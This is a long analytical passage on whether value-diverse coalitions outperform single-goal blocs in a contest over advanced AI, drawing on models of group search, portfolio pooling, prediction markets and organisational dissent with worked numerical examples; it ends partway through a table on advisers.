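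Someone assembling a team would need to know in advance how rugged the problem is. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, compares this to choosing explorers for the American West before it was mapped. Rugged country calls for climbers, hunters and botanists, while gentle country calls for the best mapmakers who can hike, but learning the terrain is part of the expedition's purpose. People preparing for a contest with advanced AI would also have to choose a team before knowing how rugged the problem is. Mayo-Wilson also doubts that real people's methods cover the full range of possible methods, since many people share an education and professional training. He points out that an extra member can never make a team worse in these models, though it can in real life.

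### Romaniega's restatement

Romaniega (2023) argues that, without the probability and the copies of agents, the theorem shows only that all the agents together do better than the best agent alone. This is true because the full group includes the best agent, its other members never make a solution worse, and by assumption one of them can help somewhere that the best agent is stuck. Romaniega adds that the same assumptions imply the much stronger result that a large enough random team always finds the perfect solution and agrees on it unanimously. Readers who find this implausible have reason to doubt the assumptions.

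He also objects to the rule that a million copies of an agent are no better than one. A million copies of Einstein would presumably divide up the work, or one would pick up where another left off. If copies can help each other, a varied team is not guaranteed to beat them. He offers a rival theorem in which ability outweighs diversity. It does not involve clones, and it uses assumptions he considers more realistic.

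In the example with three agents, Agents 2 and 3 together reach c from a, b or c, so they average 0.81 against Agent 1's 0.75. This contradicts his claim that a team without Agent 1 can't outperform Agent 1. The example contains a small case of what Hong and Page had in mind, in which two weaker agents who get stuck in different places beat any number of copies of the strongest.

The dispute doesn't rule out that a varied team can beat a team of top performers who share the same blind spots, since a team's performance isn't fixed by its members' individual scores. How often this happens is much less clear. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed the simulation and a related model that Hong and Page had used. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that neither model gives reliable evidence of when.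 The literature summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Such problems would presumably make up much of a contest over AI.

### One value function

The agents in the Hong-Page model use different methods, but they all rank solutions by the same value function. Romaniega lists this as his first assumption and notes that it is not standard in political philosophy. The relay depends on this shared ranking. In the earlier example, the second agent can build on the first one's work because both count a move from 40 to 70 as progress. If members ranked the points differently, one member's improvement could be a setback for another.

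In this report's terms, the random team and the team of the best are both single-goal blocs that differ in cognitive diversity. The model therefore bears only on the premise that varied groups search better. Hong and Page say it is plausible that people's preferences, experience and training shape the tools they use. If so, value diversity could help indirectly, but the model doesn't include that link. They also warn that groups whose members differ in identity often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust, and their model leaves out the difficulty of communicating.

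### Exploration and exploitation

A relay team can search until it runs out of improvements, but most groups have to decide how much effort to spend searching while they also use what they have already found. James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, gave this trade-off its usual name, exploration (trying new strategies) versus exploitation (using the best one known). Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so March thought that organisations that learn from experience tend to drift towards it and may get stuck with a mediocre strategy.

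March modelled an organisation whose members gradually adopt its official beliefs, while those beliefs gradually shift towards the views of members who understand reality better. The official beliefs ended up more accurate when new members conformed slowly, because once everyone agreed, the organisation had little left to learn from its members. Some turnover also helped, because recruits differed more from the official view than the people they replaced, although they knew less on average.

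Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) describes a similar effect in models of research communities. In the models, scientists choose between two treatments without knowing which works better. Each uses the treatment that currently looks better to them, observes the results for their own patients and those of certain colleagues, and updates their beliefs. Everyone may give up on the better treatment too early, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

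A group can easily abandon a better option when samples are small. Suppose the standard treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 55%. A scientist who gives the new treatment to ten patients has about a 26% chance of seeing four or fewer recover, which makes it look worse than the old one. If everyone hears of a few such results at once, they may all drop the new treatment.

In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone saw all the results agreed faster than communities with fewer links, but more often agreed on the worse treatment. With fewer links, some scientists kept testing the better treatment long enough to show that it was better. Stubborn initial beliefs had a similar benefit. But communities with both stubborn scientists and few links did badly, because diversity has to be temporary to help, and their members kept disagreeing long after the evidence should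 have settled the question.

In their 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model over a wider range of conditions and found that sparse communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, small samples and little difference between the treatments. With more scientists or more data, a fully connected community was about as reliable as a sparse one and reached agreement sooner. A large coalition with plenty of evidence might therefore gain little from holding back information.

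*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* defends the more general principle stated in its title, covering the Hong-Page model and other kinds of models. How variety is distributed within a group may matter too. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated networks of problem solvers who differed in ability or in knowledge. Mixing different abilities locally worked best at every time scale. When the problem solvers differed in knowledge, it was best in the long run to place those who knew the same things next to each other, because this preserved differences across the whole network. A coalition of several like-minded groups might therefore keep its variety longer than one in which everyone talks to everyone.

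March's and Zollman's models don't depend on differences in values either. Zollman's scientists all want to cure patients, and they explore because they receive different information or change their minds slowly. Differences in values would also last longer than is best in these models, because data can't settle them. A coalition that gets its variety from its members' values therefore can't count on that variety fading once it stops being useful.

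### The best of many tries

In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gains in problem solving to the way members' tools combine, and contrasts this with portfolio effects. In the relay, two agents reach a point that neither would have reached alone. But many strategies can't be combined this way, so a group can only try several and keep the best. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) used simulations and experiments to compare people working in sequence, each building on the last person's solution, with people working separately in a group that kept the best result. The better approach depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

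When a group keeps the best of several tries, the benefit of variety is easy to calculate. Suppose the results of N tries are normally distributed with the same mean and the same spread, and any two of them have correlation ρ. Measure each result in standard deviations from the mean. We can then write the result of try i as

√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

where Z is common to all the tries, εᵢ is specific to try i, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The common part raises or lowers every try equally, so it has no effect on which one is best, and it averages zero. Only the specific parts contribute to the expected gain:

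expected best of N tries = √(1 − ρ) × expected best of N independent tries

The expected best of ten independent tries is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. At ρ = 0.4, the factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.775 and the gain is 1.19. At ρ = 0.8, the factor is 0.447 and the gain is only 0.69. The next table shows how the gain grows with the number of tries:

| Tries | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
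| 10 | 1.54 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 1.45 |

A group at ρ = 0.8 needs about 160 tries to match ten tries at ρ = 0.4. The disadvantage increases as the groups grow, since matching a hundred tries at ρ = 0.4 would take roughly 80,000 at ρ = 0.8.

When a group searches for strategies, size can still make up for similarity, which it can't do when the group averages its judgements. As long as ρ is below 1, the best of N tries keeps improving as N grows, even if slowly. A bloc that is too uniform to judge well might therefore still search well if it could make enough tries.

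The calculation also assumes that the two groups' tries are equally good on average. With ten tries each, the group at ρ = 0.4 is ahead by 0.5 standard deviations, so it loses its advantage if its average try is worse by that much. This could easily happen to a coalition that gets its variety by including people with weak strategies.

The assumption that strategy quality is normally distributed also matters. If quality has an upper limit instead, extra variety stops helping once one attempt gets close to that limit.

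Finally, the formula assumes that the group can tell which try was best and can switch to it without loss. If the differences it measures between tries correlate at only 0.5 with the real differences, its expected gain is halved. Ten tries at ρ = 0.4 then yield a gain of about 0.60 standard deviations, less than a group that measures perfectly gains from ten tries at ρ = 0.8.

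## Does spreading bets make a coalition grow faster?

A group that can't tell which of its strategies is best may have to back several of them for years. The second premise of the case for value diversity is that spreading bets this way helps a group grow or survive. The mathematics comes mostly from investing and starts with how ups and downs affect growth.

### Why volatility slows growth

Suppose a group's resources rise by 50% in one period and fall by 50% in the next. The average change is zero, but 100 units become 150 and then 75, because the fall applies to a larger amount than the rise did.

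If a coin toss decides between the rise and the fall in each period, the group's expected holding stays at 100 units, but only because a few very lucky runs make up for many poor ones. After 20 periods, the most likely result is ten rises and ten falls, which leaves about 6 units.

Resources that grow at a rate g for T periods multiply by e^(gT), so g is the average logarithm of each period's growth factor. For a small change x, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. When a strategy's returns have mean μ and standard deviation σ (its volatility), and both are fairly small, this gives

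g = μ − σ²/2

In the coin-toss example, μ is 0 and σ is 0.5, so the formula gives −12.5% per period. The exact figure is −14.4%. The approximation improves as the changes get smaller.

### Pooling

Sharing can reduce this loss. Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, argued that cooperation arises much more naturally when random shocks multiply what individuals have than when shocks add to it or subtract from it. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, give a simple model of the effect. Entities such as cells, herds or societies repeatedly grow separately for a short time, then pool everything and share it equally.

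Pooling doesn't change the average return, but it smooths the fluctuations. The variance of the pool's return has the same form as the variance of a group of judges' average error, so for N pooled and regularly rebalanced strategies

g = μ − (σ²/2)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

This table shows the growth rates for strategies with an average return of 10% a year and a volatility of 40%:

| Correlation between strategies | One strategy alone | Ten pooled | Unlimited number pooled |
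|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.4 | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A coalition with ten strategies at ρ = 0.4 would grow 2.9 percentage points a year faster than a bloc with ten strategies at ρ = 0.8. Over 50 years, that difference would multiply the ratio of the coalition's resources to the bloc's by about 4.2. But the benefit depends heavily on volatility. At σ = 10%, fluctuations reduce a lone strategy's growth by only half a percentage point a year, so pooling can't add more than that.

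In this model, the group with the highest long-run growth rate eventually dominates, but this can take a very long time. If the coalition's fluctuations are independent of the bloc's, the coalition in the example has a chance of about 67% of being ahead after 50 years and about 92% after 500.

The formula assumes that all the strategies have the same average return and volatility, that these never change, and that one period's luck has no effect on the next. It also assumes that pooling uses up no resources, that a strategy works equally well however much the group puts into it, and that growth has no limit. Peters and Adamou mention a water lily that stops growing exponentially once it covers the pond, and *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) has a similar warning about settings where space or resources limit growth. A contest for a fixed total would have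 such a limit.

Peters and Adamou also work out what happens when members are unequal. If two members have uncorrelated returns, the one that grows faster alone should share with the slower one when

μ₁ − 3σ₁²/4 < μ₂ − σ₂²/4

When two members both have a volatility of 40%, one with an average return of 10% grows faster by pooling if the other's average return is above 2%. A partner at 2% would shrink by about 6% a year on its own. At a volatility of 20%, the partner's average return would have to be above 8%. Strong members therefore gain from pooling with much weaker partners only when returns fluctuate a lot. With many unequal members, the outcome also depends on who shares with whom, according to *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019).

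### Is long-run growth the right goal?

Peters has built a wider programme on this reasoning, called ergodicity economics. He argues that people should care about how their wealth grows over time, not about its average across all possible outcomes. Economists have fiercely criticized the programme, but they dispute what the growth formula is for, not whether it is correct.

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) derives the same growth rate and compares it with what an investor maximises in standard economic theory. In a common version of that theory, an investor who puts everything into a risky strategy values it at μ − γσ²/2, where γ measures aversion to risk. Maximising growth is the special case γ = 1. A more cautious investor with γ = 2 would gain twice as much from pooling as one with γ = 1. An investor with γ = 0 would gain nothing, because they care only about the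 expected amount, which pooling doesn't change. So in this model, a coalition member has no reason to pool if they want as many resources as possible on average and don't mind a high chance of ending up with very little.

Peters and Adamou reply in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) that someone who maximises expected utility is certain to lose utility over time, unless their utility function happens to match the way their wealth grows. Their argument depends on having a lot of time. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, show that choosing by growth rate can go badly wrong in a short contest. In their example, someone with $10,000 has to choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first has the higher growth rate, but it divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, so they are sure to end up with less than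 a cent. The second multiplies their wealth by ten in each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out practically everything. More than 99.9% of the time, it leaves them with $10 million.

The second process has the lower average growth rate because its wipe-out is so extreme, yet almost everyone would choose it. Over 100,000 rounds, the wipe-out would almost certainly happen. The weight a coalition should give to long-run growth therefore depends on how many rounds the contest lasts.

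### Coexistence without pooling

Members of a coalition can also coexist, each keeping what its own strategy earns. If the coalition divides its resources equally among N strategies and never moves anything between them, it ends up with the average of what each strategy would have produced with all the resources. That average is at least 1/N of what the best strategy would have produced, so over T periods the coalition's growth rate falls short of the best strategy's by at most ln(N)/T per period.

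Cuchiero, Schachermayer and Wong (2016), in *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numéraire portfolio*, give this argument for stocks and call it almost trivial. It requires no assumptions about probability, so it holds however the strategies turn out. With ten strategies, the penalty is at most 4.6 percentage points a year over 50 years and 0.46 points a year over 500 years.

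The shrinking penalty is less reassuring for someone who measures success by final share. A penalty of 4.6 percentage points a year for 50 years and one of 0.46 points a year for 500 years both leave the coalition with a tenth of what the best strategy would have produced. If a bloc that began at the same size had put everything into that strategy from the start, the coalition would end up with about 9% of the combined total.

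But the bloc would have to pick the right strategy. Suppose one of the ten will far outgrow the others and nobody knows which. If the bloc picks one at random, it has a 10% chance of picking the winner, which leaves the coalition with 9%. Otherwise the coalition ends up with almost everything, because it put a tenth of its resources into the winner. Its expected share is about 91%. This is a much stronger argument for spreading bets than the growth formula provides. It doesn't require anyone to pool, but it does require the coalition to include the winning strategy.

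Whether the coalition should also rebalance depends on how the strategies differ. Cuchiero and colleagues describe a market in which one stock never changes and another alternately halves and doubles. An investor who holds either or both without trading gains nothing over an even number of periods. An investor who returns to an equal split after every period has their wealth multiplied by 3/4 and then by 3/2, a gain of an eighth every two periods. *Online Learning* (2019) gives the same example and puts the growth at about 6% a period. The gain comes from buying more of the volatile stock each time it falls and selling some each time it rises.

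Rebalancing reduces growth when one strategy keeps outperforming the other. Suppose one doubles every period and the other doesn't grow. An equal split left alone for ten periods multiplies the initial sum by about 512. Rebalancing after every period multiplies it by only about 58, because the investor keeps moving money from the better strategy to the worse one.

Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, found a method that works in both cases. *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996) compares an investor with the best fixed mix of stocks, chosen with hindsight and rebalanced every period. The investor imagines giving an equal share of money to a separate manager for every possible mix. Each manager keeps rebalancing to their own mix, and they pool their money only at the end. The final sum is the average of what the managers end up with, and the most successful managers come to account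 for most of it. In the long run, the investor's growth rate matches that of the best mix, even if the market is designed to thwart the investor, provided that price changes stay within fixed bounds. *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs* (Blum and Kalai, 1999) extended the result to markets where trading costs money.

The qualification "in the long run" matters here too. Cover and Ordentlich, in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, proved a limit on the shortfall that holds for any number of periods. For ten assets and no outside information, this limit is about 37 percentage points per period after 50 periods, and still nearly 6 after 500. It would therefore give a coalition little assurance in a short contest, although the coalition's actual shortfall might be much smaller.

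### Who ends up with the gains

A coalition's overall growth rate doesn't show how its individual members fare. Suppose ten members start with equal resources, and one member's strategy makes its resources grow by 8% a year while the other nine grow by 2%. After 50 years, the successful member holds 69% of the coalition's resources. After 500, it holds nearly all of them. The coalition's overall growth rate rises from 4.1% over the first 50 years to 7.5% over the full 500, but only because of this concentration.

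If the member with the best strategy ends up with a share s of the resources of a coalition of N members after time T, the coalition's growth rate is lower than that strategy's by exactly ln(Ns)/T. This shortfall is zero when all members do equally well, since s is then 1/N, and reaches its maximum, ln(N)/T, only when one member holds everything. The coalition can therefore win the contest even if most of its members' values end up with few of its resources.

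The same process applies to beliefs in prediction markets. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied traders who each bet the fraction of their wealth that maximises its long-run growth. The market price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. For example, two traders start with equal wealth. One thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening each time, and the other thinks it has a 50% chance. If it happens eight times out of ten, the first trader's share of their combined wealth rises from 50% to 87%. The market price moves towards the more accurate trader's estimate, even though neither trader has changed their mind. If N traders start with equal wealth, the market's total error, measured on a logarithmic scale, never exceeds the best trader's by more than ln(N).

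In such a market, a varied group becomes wiser because members who are wrong lose influence. A value-diverse coalition that worked this way would shift influence to the members with the best forecasts or strategies, whatever their goals.

When success has nothing to do with values, each of ten equal members has a one in ten chance of being the big winner, so coexistence works like a lottery. Christiano suggests lotteries as one way for people with different goals to concentrate their influence. A member who values every unit of resources equally would be as happy with a lottery ticket as with a guaranteed tenth of the total, but someone who mainly wants one river kept for salmon would much prefer the guaranteed tenth.

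Christiano also suggests dividing what a coalition produces equitably and negotiating later about how to use it. One way is to pool and divide everything each year, so members whose strategies did well give resources to those whose strategies did badly. In the example with ten members, this would keep everyone equal but reduce the coalition's growth to 2.6% a year. After 50 years, the coalition would have less than half of what it would have had without pooling, because it would keep moving resources out of its best strategy.

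Sharing ownership would avoid that loss. Each of the ten members could keep a tenth of the claim on its own strategy and trade the rest for a tenth of the claim on each of the others. The resources would stay with the strategy that earned them, and every member would own a tenth of the final total, much as Cover's managers pool their money only at the end. But Cover's managers are hypothetical. A real member that held 69% of the coalition's resources would have to hand over most of them, and the other nine, with 31% between them, might be unable to force it to.

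Yearly pooling requires smaller transfers, but members are tempted to leave after every good year. Suppose two members have uncorrelated returns with 40% volatility, and after a very good year one holds twice as much as the other. If the richer member leaves before the next division, it keeps 2 units instead of 1.5. Staying would raise its annual growth rate by 4 percentage points, so making up the difference would take about seven years. A member who expects the contest to end sooner than that does better by leaving. Peters and Adamou acknowledge that anyone who looks only at expected holdings has good reason to break the pact. A single-goal bloc largely avoids this problem because its members don't care which of them holds the resources.

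Models of taxation suggest that sharing can still help a lot when luck matters enough. *Redistribution spurs growth by using a portfolio effect on human capital* (2012) models three levels of risk. Even at the lowest, wealth grows by 25% a period on average but its geometric mean shrinks by 20%, so someone who shares nothing typically becomes poorer. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) describes how redistribution can turn such a decline into growth, with larger populations benefiting more and the best tax rate depending on the cost of administration.

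These models leave out the possibility that people work or invest less when they have to share the proceeds. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) assumes that redistribution can reduce average growth, and finds that beyond a certain tax rate, higher taxes make wealth more concentrated. A coalition that took too much from its most successful members might therefore end up poorer and less equal, even before counting the resources needed to coordinate the scheme.

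### Where the comparison with investing breaks down

A contest over AI might be decided only once, whereas an investor who has a bad year can usually try again. In a single round, splitting resources ten ways could leave the coalition with a tenth of what its best strategy would have produced. Some strategies also need a minimum scale. If a chip factory costs half of the coalition's resources, ten members who each have a tenth of those resources and start their own factory will finish none.

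The weaker side may even want more volatility. Suppose a coalition has 40 units, a bloc has 60, and whoever has more after one round takes everything. If the coalition spreads its bets and reliably keeps its 40 units, it loses. If it bets all 40 on a coin flip that either doubles them or loses them, it wins half the time, even though its expected holding before the winner takes everything is still 40 units.

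Strategies in a political or military contest can interfere with each other, whereas buying one company's shares doesn't normally damage another company. One member's secret weapons programme could ruin another's attempt to negotiate, and a third member could undo the secrecy by publishing its research. In the earlier example with a volatility of 40% and a correlation of 0.4, going from five pooled strategies to ten raises growth by only about half a percentage point a year. If interference from the five extra strategies lowers the average return by more than that, the coalition grows faster without them.

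A rival may also copy whatever works. In the earlier example of ten members with strategies that yield 8% or 2% growth, if everyone could see after ten years which strategy was best, a bloc that had been growing at 2% could switch to it and have 30 times its starting resources by year 50. A coalition whose members all kept their own strategies would have 8 times its starting resources. If the other nine members also switched after ten years, the coalition would have 32 times, but its advantage over the bloc would almost disappear, because the bloc would get most of the benefit of the coalition's experiments without bearing the losses from the failures. Members who objected to the winning strategy might refuse to switch, which would leave the coalition far behind.

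Some strategies are hard for anyone but the bloc to copy. Christiano notes that an agent that doesn't care whether the world is destroyed can use productive but dangerous strategies that more cautious agents can't. He doesn't consider this a big problem overall because he thinks causing extinction deliberately is much easier than causing it by accident, but he says he could easily be wrong.

Finally, one disaster could hit every member. The growth formula describes fluctuations that a group can recover from, not permanent ruin. Suppose each of ten members has a 1% chance of ruin every year. If their disasters are independent, the chance that all ten will be ruined within 50 years is about 1 in 11,000. If a single disaster would ruin them all, the chance is 39%, the same as for one member. Even if the shared disaster has only a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the risk over 50 years is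 almost 5%, far greater than the risk that independent disasters will ruin all ten.

Spreading bets can also create this kind of risk. If ten members each pursue a different technology, and each technology independently has a 0.1% chance per year of destroying everyone, the chance of destruction within 50 years is again 39%. With only one technology, it would be about 5%.

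## Do different values produce different strategies and errors?

In the models of judgement, search and growth, groups do better when their members' errors or strategies differ, but none of the models requires the members to want different things. The case for value diversity therefore needs its third premise, that different values produce different errors or strategies. Scott Page, whose work provides much of the support for varied groups, is cautious about that premise.

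In *The Difference* (2007), Page distinguishes fundamental preferences, which are about outcomes, from instrumental preferences, which are about how to achieve them. He thinks disagreement about how to achieve outcomes can be useful, and that only disagreement about the outcomes themselves is inherently a problem. But he sees an indirect benefit in wanting different outcomes, because people tend to acquire the tools that help them get what they want, so a group that wants many things may end up with a wider range of tools.

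This indirect benefit takes time. Imagine two hydrologists who are identical except that one wants to protect farmland and the other wants to protect salmon. If a town council asked them how high the river would rise next spring, both would give the same forecast, with the same error, because they have the same training and data. A year later their forecasts might differ, because one would have spent the year measuring soil and the other counting fish. But the council could have got much the same result by paying the first hydrologist to count fish.

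### When one member's improvement is another's setback

The direct problem shows up as soon as people with different values try to search in relay. Suppose the town has an old weir that blocks the salmon. The alternatives are a new barrier with a fish pass, which protects the fields but is expensive, and a wetland, which is cheaper and good for fish but floods the fields. Three council members agree on all these facts and rank the options as follows:

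| Member | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Barrier | Weir | Wetland |
| Angler | Wetland | Barrier | Weir |
| Taxpayer | Weir | Wetland | Barrier |

If every change needs unanimous consent, the council's search stops at the weir. The taxpayer blocks the barrier, and both the farmer and the taxpayer block the wetland. The council would also be stuck if it had started with either of the other options, because each one is somebody's favourite.

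Majority voting restarts the search, but the search never settles on an option. The farmer and the angler vote to replace the weir with the barrier, the angler and the taxpayer then vote to replace the barrier with the wetland, and the farmer and the taxpayer vote to bring back the weir. The council has then paid for three rounds of construction and is back where it began. If all three members shared any one of these rankings, they would go straight to its top option and stay there.

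A bargain might end the deadlock. For example, the farmer and the angler could offer to pay the taxpayer's share of the barrier, but would do so only if the barrier was worth that much to them.

### Gaus's dilemma

The philosopher Gerald Gaus studied a larger version of this problem, in societies whose members disagree about justice, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He restated the argument in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (2018), a reply to the book's critics. He uses "perspective" to mean a set of standards for judging societies and a view of which features matter, how they interact and which societies resemble each other. His "fundamental diversity insight" is that people who use only one perspective tend to get stuck at a poor local optimum, and that other perspectives can reveal better options nearby. His "fundamental diversity dilemma" is that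 people will struggle to understand a radically different perspective, even when they could learn something important from it.

One of his examples concerns a democratic socialist. Officials run public services in her society, and markets decide everything else. She wants voters to control public services, incomes and jobs. She scores the present society at 50 and her ideal at 100. Putting public services to a vote would bring society closer to her ideal, but the rich might dominate the vote, so she scores the result at 40. Letting officials set incomes would score 60, but it seems to lead away from democratic control. She has to choose between making society better now and making it more like her ideal.

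Another perspective might remove this conflict by treating official control of incomes as a stage on the way to democratic control. But someone with that perspective can have the same ideal and give each society the same score, differing only in how they map the possibilities, which is cognitive diversity. Gaus's perspectives combine such maps with standards of value, so his argument for diversity isn't specifically an argument for diversity of values. Much of the difficulty in the dilemma comes from the standards, because people who reject an ideal see little value in what others find while searching for it.

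Gaus thinks overlapping communities can reduce the problem. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may each dismiss everything the other believes. But the evangelical may talk to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist, so ideas can still travel between the two. If each of the three links passes on a useful idea half the time, the idea gets through one time in eight. With five independent chains like this, the chance that it gets through at least once is about 49%.

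In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, Gaus (2018) calls moral diversity a "critical resource" that free societies use to discover better ways of living. But he is describing an open-ended process, and a coalition in a contest might lose before a useful idea has passed through all the necessary intermediaries.

Page accepts much of Gaus's argument about whole societies, but he notes that some problems, such as designing a wing, come with a reliable way to score any proposal. Coalition members who can't understand one another's outlook can still agree that one chip is faster than another. The dilemma therefore matters less for technical problems than for decisions about how the coalition should govern itself.

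### Work that nobody would pay for

Different aims are more useful when they lead people to do valuable work that others have too little reason to do. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) models a market in which innovators can improve the technology now in use or an alternative that will become useful later. Whoever improves the alternative will probably earn little, because someone else is likely to improve it again before it reaches the market. Since society benefits more from this early work than the innovator does, the market invests too little in alternatives.

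Suppose an improvement to a cleaner alternative technology would be worth 100 to whoever owned the latest version when the technology came into use. Each year, the technology has a 5% chance of coming into use, and a rival has a 20% chance of superseding the improvement. If these rates are constant, the innovator profits in 5/(5 + 20), or a fifth, of cases, so the expected reward is 20. If the research costs 40, nobody will do it for profit. A researcher who cares about clean air, and would give up 20 to see the technology advance, might still do it.

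Acemoglu calls the diversity of researchers a "partial (imperfect) remedy" for the market's failure. It helps only if researchers are willing to give up profit and the alternatives that attract them turn out to be useful. He also mentions differences in competence and ideas, so values aren't the only source of this diversity.

In the model, a social planner would choose a more diverse set of research projects than the market does, and the economy would grow faster as a result. The planner doesn't need researchers with unusual tastes, because the planner counts the benefit to later innovators. A bloc whose members don't compete with one another for profit resembles the planner more than the market, so it could diversify its research more easily, without relying on diverse values. The argument therefore mainly shows how value diversity could help a coalition overcome a weakness of its own.

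In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community may do best if some of its members pursue a less promising method. If every scientist chooses the most promising method, nobody will pursue the others. Kitcher showed that a desire for credit can lead some scientists to choose a less promising one.

Suppose ten scientists are looking for the structure of a molecule. There is a 60% chance that method A will find it, a 30% chance that only method B will, and a 10% chance that neither will. One scientist is enough to make the right method succeed. If all ten choose A, the community succeeds 60% of the time. If those who used the successful method share the credit equally, each can expect 6% of it. The first to switch to B can expect 30%, so some will switch. Once seven are using A and three are using B, nobody can gain by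 switching, and the community succeeds 90% of the time.

Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defended on similar grounds the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Repeating a discovery adds little, so the custom encourages scientists to work where they are likely to add something new.

Kitcher's scientists divide their labour because they are rivals who each want credit for themselves. Their goals conflict, but they all want the same kind of thing, and the community would gain nothing more if one of them also cared about something unrelated to the research. A group that cared only about finding the molecule could divide its labour the same way by assigning someone to a second method, provided its members could see what the others were doing.

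### Disagreement inside an organisation

Differences in aims can also stop decision makers from ignoring evidence. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organisation in which a decision maker chooses a project and an implementer carries it out. The decision maker knows more about which project is likely to succeed, and each of them may prefer one project for its own sake.

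An example shows how disagreement can help. Suppose the evidence favours project A half the time and project B half the time. With full effort, the project that the evidence favours has an 80% chance of success and the other has a 40% chance. The manager values success at 3 for A and 1 for B. The worker gives full effort to the project they prefer and 60% effort to the other, so the other project's chance of success is 60% of what it would be with full effort.

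Suppose the worker also prefers A. When the evidence favours B, choosing A is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the manager, and choosing B is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.48. The manager therefore always chooses A, and the organisation succeeds 60% of the time.

If the worker instead prefers B, then when the evidence favours B, choosing A is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.72 to the manager and choosing B is worth 0.8, so the manager now follows the evidence. The organisation succeeds 48% of the time when the evidence favours A and 80% of the time when it favours B, or 64% overall. Landier and colleagues identify a further benefit, which is that dissent makes the decision maker's choices more credible. In the example, when the manager chooses A, the worker can infer that the evidence favours it and may then work harder than the calculation assumes.

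However, the worker is less motivated when the manager chooses A. If the worker gave only 40% effort to A instead of 60%, the organisation would succeed 56% of the time, less often than one whose members both preferred A. Dissent therefore helps only if better decisions outweigh the lost effort.

A group that cares only about success would do better still, succeeding 80% of the time, because its manager would always follow the evidence and its worker would always give full effort. Landier and colleagues show that opposing biases can be better than a shared bias, but a bloc that shares a final goal doesn't necessarily share a bias towards one way of achieving it.

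Shared aims can also weaken motivation. Prasad and Tomaino (2014) argue in *Heterogeneity in Organizations* that when resources are scarce and members care about similar missions, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose restoring a stretch of river is worth 10 to each of two people. The work requires only one of them, and the effort would reduce that person's benefit by 6. If they can't agree on who will do it, each is indifferent between volunteering and waiting when the other has a 40% chance of volunteering, because both choices are then worth 4. If both volunteer with that probability, there is a 36% chance that nobody does the work. If only one of them cared about the river, that person would do it.

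The two people in this example share a mission but not all of their interests, because each wants to limit their own effort. Members of a bloc who cared only about the shared goal wouldn't leave useful work undone to spare themselves effort. They would only have to avoid duplicating each other's work.

Another argument for hiring someone with different values comes from *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), which argues that investors who want both profits and social impact may do best with a manager who cares more about impact than they do. Profits are easier to measure, so investors can reward them more precisely. A large bonus for profits might lead a manager who shared the investors' preferences to neglect impact, but a manager more committed to impact would resist. The argument depends on one goal being harder to measure than the other. It also assumes the investors agree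 on what they want, so a single-goal bloc could in principle use the same method.

### Advisers who disagree about facts

An organisation may also want a dissenter who will look for evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker choosing an adviser who has the same preferences about decisions but may start with different beliefs about the world. Finding evidence takes effort, and the adviser can hide evidence but can't forge it.

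An adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision maker's works harder to find evidence but also has more reason to hide evidence that contradicts that opinion. Che and Kartik show that a decision maker who can choose from a wide range of advisers should pick one with a somewhat different opinion. The decision maker should also keep control of the decision, because an adviser who could act on their own opinion would have less reason to find evidence that might persuade someone else.

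A simplified version shows why differences in values don't have the same effect. Suppose a council wants to build a barrier exactly as high as the next flood, and measures its loss by the square of the error in metres. Without a study, it will build to the height it expects. A study would reveal the true height, and for now we assume that the adviser has to report it. Each adviser's uncertainty about the height has a variance of 1:

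| Adviser | Expected loss without a study | Expected loss with a study | Gain from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the council about everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
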